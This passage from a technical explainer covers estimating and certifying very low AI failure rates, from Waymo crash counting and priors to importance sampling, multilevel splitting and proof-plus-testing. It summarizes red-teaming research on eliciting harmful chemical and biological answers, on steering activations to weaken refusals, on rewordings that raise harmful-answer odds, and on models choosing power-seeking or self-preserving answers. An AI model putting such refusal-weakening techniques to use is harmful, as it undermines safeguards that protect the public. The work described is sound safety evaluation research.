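The limit also depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, but only if something touched its vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes 12 cases in which someone crashed into a moving Waymo, and two in which nothing hit the Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. His death is a failure if the rule counts every fatal crash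 involving a Waymo, but it may well not be if the rule counts only deaths the software could have prevented. With so few events, classifying one differently can change the limit by a large factor.

### Where a prior for a neural network could come from

The 90% in the example is an assumption. Zhao, Robu and colleagues say in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that nobody has yet found a way to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars. For a neural network, the possible sources of prior evidence are its training process, its predecessors, inspection of its internals, and formal proof.

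A developer might argue that its training process has always produced reliable models. Littlewood and Strigini applied the rule of succession to this argument in their 1993 paper. If a method has met its reliability goal on all n earlier products, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n+1)/(n+2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes. But the developer must know that each earlier product met the goal, and confirming a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of use of each one. Learning theory also provides bounds based on training, but the best ones for language models still leave gaps of several percentage points.

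The new product must also resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity. This objection seems especially serious for AI models, because developers usually change the data, size and training method between generations, often to produce abilities the earlier models lacked.

**Earlier versions.** If the new version is only a small update, the developer may be fairly sure that it is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how this belief affects the amount of testing needed. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough with the 90% prior. If the developer is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If the developer is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

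The old record cannot make up for a 20% chance that the update made things worse, which explains the apparent paradox in that last figure. The old version had its own 90% prior, but the assessor has said only how the new version compares with it. An assessor who can justify a separate 90% prior for the new version would do better to use that.

A long history of repairs doesn't remove this doubt. Software engineers fit curves called *reliability growth models* to the times between failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest fix. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program that, early in testing, had to be tested for 22 times its average time between failures to reach that average. Later it took 70 times the average, because the remaining faults were rarer. Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 528 occasions on which a human took over from a Waymo test car. They found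 the models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe, because the latest change could break the trend with no sign until the next failure.

**Inspection of the network's internals.** *Interpretability* research tries to work out how a network produces its outputs. Suppose the pharmacy's assessor starts with a 50% probability that the assistant meets the goal of one failure in 100,000, then uses an inspection that flags 80% of assistants that miss the goal and none that meet it. If it doesn't flag this assistant, the probability rises to 83%, and the number of clean prompts needed to reach 95% falls from 2,973 to 1,348. With an inspection that flags only 20% of assistants that miss the goal, the number falls to 2,748.

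The inspection's value therefore depends on its detection rate. We would have to measure that rate on networks with known faults, which has the same weakness as planting flaws for a red team. Some faults, such as the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, may be impossible to detect by inspection.

A mathematical proof can cover every input, which no test can. But in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini objected that a proof can contain an error, in which case the true failure rate could be anything. They also objected that a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. By 2011, they found that the tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor can't say whether a proof justifies a prior of 90% or 99.9%.

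The formal description is the harder problem for a chat assistant, because nobody can write down precisely what makes an answer safe. Proof is more promising for a small conventional program that limits what the network can do. Zhao and colleagues suggest this for cars, where a separate safety system without machine learning might stop the vehicle. The pharmacy could prevent the assistant from writing doses itself and have an ordinary program insert them from an approved table. Engineers could check that program thoroughly and might justify a high probability that it never inserts a dose above the licensed limit.

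That prior would cover only the inserted numbers. The assistant could still select the wrong medicine's entry, or tell a customer to take twice the usual amount without using an inserted number. Retraining the assistant could also change how often it makes these errors, even though the program that inserts the doses stays the same.

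## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A prior adds evidence from outside the tests, but a developer can also get more evidence from the tests themselves by recording more than whether the system passed. Suppose two versions of the pharmacy assistant both pass the same 3,000 tests. One had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a dangerous answer to any of the prompts. The other had a 1% chance of recommending an overdose on several of them, and happened not to. The pass records would not distinguish the two versions, but the probability each gave to dangerous answers would.

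Researchers have used this kind of information in four ways. They extend a trend in output probabilities to larger numbers of prompts, sample from a modified model that fails more often, approach a rare failure through a series of less rare steps, or prove part of a program correct and test the rest. All four methods are meant for failure rates so low that plain sampling would need a huge number of failure-free tests to bound them. But each requires an assumption that the ordinary bound doesn't, and only combining proof with testing produces a certificate.

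### Extending a trend to deployment scale

Because a language model picks its words at random, each prompt has its own probability of producing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the paper measures how the highest probabilities grow as more prompts are tested within a small set, then extends the trend to a much larger set.

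Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The fitted form is a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a·ψ + b, where ψ = −ln(−ln Q(n))

The tester finds a and b from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. Rearranging gives −ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k), where C and k are constants, so the negative logarithm of the top probability shrinks as a power of n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this scale.

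Suppose the developer measures each of 1,000 customer messages for its chance of getting a dangerous answer. One message in 100 has more than a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent fell by a third, from 6 to 4, between one message in 100 and one in 1,000. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold step, it will be 2.7 for one message in 10,000, 1.8 for one in 100,000 and 1.2 for one in a million. The worst message in a million would then get a dangerous answer about 6.5% of the time, although no message in the test came close to that.

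Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁶ by repeated sampling would take millions of answers to each prompt. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead picked a specific harmful sentence and calculated its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. This takes a single run of the model, but it leaves out every other wording of the same harmful information.

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers used a model to write 100,000 requests for instructions. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024.

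The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a straight line to the top ten, did worse. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. One reason for the large errors is that each line depends on only ten points, so a few unusual requests in the small set can tilt it.

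The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer. They tested these forecasts for up to 500,000 requests. Forecasts based on 1,000 requests were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20.

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 complete answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. This test was easier in one respect, because the probabilities were high enough to measure by sampling. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

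Forecasts also worked for requests that weren't attacks. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and measured how likely each made the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest such probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But the average error was 14 points for questions where no system prompt in the small set had made the bad answer more likely than not, which are the cases where developers most need forecasts.

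All these tests drew the small and large sets from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test a change in the kind of prompt or attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, but they tested it only up to about a thousand times the size of the small set.

A straight line can't reveal a failure with a separate cause. Suppose one customer message in 20,000 mentions a medicine that the assistant always confuses with another. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of including none of these. The other messages may still produce a straight line, and the forecast for 90,000 messages will miss the four or five that mention the medicine and are therefore certain to fail. The result is an estimate, because the small sample can't rule out such failures and the forecasts have no proven margin of error.

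### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fix one prompt and estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to it. They first showed why a single answer per prompt is not enough. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and a judge model graded the answers:

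| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one most-probable answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. False alarms too rare to matter in an ordinary test can therefore make up most of an estimate of a very low rate.

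To avoid taking 10,000 samples for every prompt, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. The tester draws answers from a modified model that fails often, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the modification. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, let q(x) be the probability that the modified model gives it, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate of the original model is

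Σ p(x)·h(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·h(x)

The two sides are equal because q(x) cancels. The right side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)]·h(x) over answers from the modified model. The tester can therefore sample k answers x₁ to x_k from that model and compute

estimate = (1/k)·Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)]·h(xᵢ)

As long as q(x) is above zero for every failure the original model can produce, this estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true failure rate.

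Suppose the assistant recommends a double dose in one of 100,000 answers to a certain question, always in the same words, and the modified version does so half the time. In 1,000 answers from the modified version, about 500 recommend a double dose. Each of those answers has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or one in 50,000. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 answers gives an estimate of about one in 100,000, the correct rate. Sampling from the original assistant would take 100,000 answers, on average, to produce one such failure.

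The best modified model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single sample would give that rate exactly. But building this model requires already knowing which answers are failures and how likely they are.

Angell and colleagues approximate it with *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They compare the activations for harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two sets differ, and partly remove that direction so that the model refuses less often. To keep the modified model close to the original, they also blend the two models' probabilities at every token and switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by searching on a tenth of the requests.

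With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling of 10,000 answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested with 20 ordinary but leading questions. Its advantage over plain sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

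The estimates also showed how much a failure rate depends on wording. The researchers had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering one request harmfully was 5 in a trillion, but for one rewording of it the estimate was 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. A low rate for a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low for other wordings of the same request.

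They then used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, and each request had 25, so nearly every request must have appeared in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting them for new requests.

### How importance sampling can miss failures

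An unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose the assistant also fails in a second way, by leaving out a dangerous interaction between two medicines in one answer in 10,000. The modified version, built to recommend overdoses, does this in only one answer in a million.

The true failure rate is now 11 in 100,000. If the developer samples 1,000 answers from the modified version, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them is missing an interaction warning. The estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, one-eleventh of the true rate. In the other 0.1% of experiments, an answer with a missing warning appears, and its weight of 100 pushes the estimate up to about 10%. The average over all experiments is correct, but a developer runs the experiment once and will almost certainly get the low figure. The developer can't tell from the results that this figure is too low, because the 500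 overdoses in the sample have similar weights.

Blending the two models at every token makes every answer possible in theory, but an important failure can still be far too rare to appear. A half-and-half blend gives each token at least half its original probability, so a 100-token answer is guaranteed only 1/2^100, or about 1/10^30, of its original probability.

Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 plain samples, and they left out requests for which plain sampling had found no failures. Their estimates are well supported down to about one in 10,000, but no independent evidence supports the figure of 5 in a trillion. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero, which can't be true of a model that gives every string some probability. The estimate for a rewording of that request was 14%.

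Importance sampling is better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. The estimate is never negative, and its average is never above the true rate, even if the modified model misses some failures, so the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times the true rate. If the grader raises no false alarms, an estimate of 2% supports the claim that the true rate is at least 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A certificate of safety would need a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true rate, but no similar rule provides one.

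The method also requires access to the model's internals, so the pharmacy couldn't use it on a model it rents from another company. The tests so far cover single questions to small models that don't reason before answering.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem in which only the prompts are random. They estimated how often a random input makes a model produce a particular token when the model always outputs its most probable next token. They compared two methods on small models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, while activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and uses it to estimate the chance of an extreme value. Importance sampling did better, and both methods beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton also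 point out that training a model to lower such an estimate would generalise adversarial training, which corrects a model on bad inputs that someone has already found.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, added a method called *multilevel splitting*. It needs a score that shows how close each case came to the rare event. Here the score is the gap between the model's preference for the target token and its preference for the strongest alternative, and the event happens when the gap is above zero. The method works like this:

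1. Draw 1,000 random cases and compute their scores.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores, and note that 10% passed this level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level.
4. Repeat until the cases reach the event, then multiply the shares that passed.

If 10% of cases pass at each of nine levels, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, and the estimate requires many thousands of calculations instead of billions. The milestone method for dangerous tasks uses a similar multiplication, but here each level starts from cases that passed the previous one, not from situations that a tester prepared. Copying is the weak point, because the method discards cases with unpromising early scores, even if those are the cases that would have led to real failures.

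Text is hard to change by small amounts, so Parulekar and Liu change the model's final-layer activations instead. They fit a distribution to the activations that real inputs produce, then move the copies within it. This adds two possible sources of error. The fitted distribution may be wrong in its extremes, which seems to have made some estimates far too low. The copies may also reach activations that no input could produce.

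The tests used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true probabilities were estimated by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the estimates for the rarest tokens have a standard error of nearly 50%.

Common scores for comparing the methods' errors become infinite if an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. One setting penalizes both about equally, while another, which closely matches Wu and Hilton's score, penalizes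 an estimate ten times too low almost five times as much as one ten times too high.

The ranking depended on this setting. When both kinds of error counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted more, extrapolation beat splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the target token, so it returned zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment could have hidden some of these zeros, which may partly explain why importance sampling looked better in their comparison.

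For a safety claim, a method that usually overestimates the failure rate is the more cautious choice. But a tendency to overestimate doesn't provide a proven error rate, and Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk rather than to certify safety. The event they study is also very far from a real failure, since it concerns one token after a string of independently chosen tokens, in models that are tiny by current standards.

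Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated the probabilities of whole passages of text. They studied how often an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories continues one fixed opening with text that is very hard to read. Their method takes one continuation, cuts it at a random point and lets the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. Repeating this many times with an increasingly strong preference for difficult text produces many rare continuations, and a reweighting formula corrects for that preference.

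Dorman and colleagues tested this method and plain sampling with roughly 400 million tokens each, which for plain sampling meant about four million continuations. The new method reached probability densities several powers of ten lower than plain sampling could, with much narrower relative margins of error in the extremes. However, some estimates for the rarest outcomes changed by almost their own size when they doubled the length of the run. They conclude that these estimates are probably right only to within a factor of ten.

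Their approach needs only the text the model produces, because the model's own probabilities cancel in the reweighting formula. Someone without access to the model's internals could therefore use it, if the model can continue a text from any point.

The method also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the failure, and readability suits it well. Many of the hardest passages were one syllable repeated dozens of times, because the formula treats long words as difficult. A developer looking for dangerous doses could measure the size of the recommended dose. A warning is either present or absent, so it is much less clear what to measure when looking for a missing one. A poor measure could lead the search to strange text that no one would call a failure.

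### Proving most of a program and testing the rest

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines testing with proof. Suppose a proof shows that a program is correct on all inputs outside a region R, and that a random input falls in R with probability w. If the program fails on a share r of the inputs in R, its overall failure rate is w·r. To certify a tolerated rate ε, the tester only needs to show that r is at most ε/w. At 95% confidence, this takes about 3w/ε tests drawn from R, with no failures.

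Testing alone takes about three billion runs without a failure to certify a failure rate of one in a billion. If the proof covers all but one input in 1,000, the number falls to three million, and if it covers all but one in a million, to 3,000. If the share of inputs left out is no larger than the permitted failure rate, no tests are needed, because the program would meet the limit even if it failed on all of those inputs. Ray and Thakkar derived these reductions mathematically and didn't test a program to the one-in-a-billion standard.

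The DiSE tool finds the provable regions automatically. In one example, a safety monitor reads a whole number that is usually small. It always returns "safe" for numbers below 50, and might have a fault for larger ones. A program that solves logical formulas proves the result for the smaller numbers, which make up 99.43% of inputs, in one call. The condition for larger numbers is too complicated for the solver, so DiSE draws test inputs only from those numbers. Each of these tests gives about as much evidence as 175 tests on ordinary inputs.

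The tool chooses at each step whether to prove or to test, so it uses a bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops, which requires somewhat more tests. The final interval includes the remaining uncertainty from sampling and the full probability of any region that the tool neither proved nor tested. The result is a certificate if the solver is correct and the tester knows the distribution of inputs exactly.

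In an experiment with a program that classifies computer loads, DiSE took about 520 runs to decide whether the failure rate was above or below a limit, however close the limit was to the true rate. Plain sampling couldn't decide within 200,000 runs when the two were within 0.05 percentage points of each other. On 126 small programs from a public collection, DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59, while plain sampling found none exactly. But plain sampling gave a narrower interval for the median program, because many of the rates were close to zero.

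The method suits ordinary programs because their branches divide the inputs into regions that a solver can handle separately. Even so, it can't handle many programs. Of the 601 in the original collection, the researchers had to exclude 158 that used unsupported features, such as fractional numbers, and 147 that took too long.

A large language model is much harder to analyze. It does essentially the same arithmetic for every prompt, so it has no branches that separate easy prompts from difficult ones. That arithmetic involves billions of fractional numbers, which DiSE doesn't support. The tester would also need a formal definition of a bad answer and the exact probability of every region of possible prompts. Even then, a proof wouldn't reduce the number of tests much unless it covered most prompts. If w is 90%, the number falls by only a tenth.

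The pharmacy could still use the method on the whole service. Suppose 90% of customers press a button for opening hours or order status and get a reply from an ordinary program, and only 10% type a question to the assistant. If engineers prove that the ordinary program is correct, the assistant can fail on 1% of typed questions without raising the service's overall failure rate above 0.1%. Certifying this takes 299 clean tests instead of 2,995. The pharmacy also needs a reliable upper limit on the share of customers who type questions, which it can get from its logs without grading any answers.

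### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Added assumption | Lowest rate reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many answers to each prompt | The trend continues, and future prompts come from the same source | The worst of 90,000 prompts, forecast from 1,000 or fewer | Estimate |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's internals | The modified model often produces every important kind of failure | About 1 in 10,000 with an independent check; 5 in a trillion without one | Estimate |
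| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | The model's internals | The score leads towards the failures, and the fitted distribution is accurate | 1 in a billion, for single tokens in tiny models | Estimate |
| Proof plus sampling (Ray and Thakkar) | The program's source code | The solver is correct, and the input distribution is known exactly | 1 in a billion by calculation; exact rates for some small programs | Certificate |

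A developer can still use an estimate from one of the first three methods to decide where to look for problems. If the estimate is high, the developer can fix the system before running the thousands of tests that a certificate requires. Those tests are still necessary if the estimate is low.

Ray and Thakkar show that importance sampling can be part of a certificate if the weights have a known maximum and the tester adds a margin of error that is valid for a finite sample. For a language model, a simple way to keep every weight at or below 2 is to take half the answers from the original model and half from the modified one, and treat them all as draws from an equal mixture of the two. But if the modified model never produces some kind of failure, only the answers from the original model can reveal it. After 1,000 answers, 500 of them from the original, the 95% upper limit on the rate of that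 kind of failure is 0.6%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 had come from the original.
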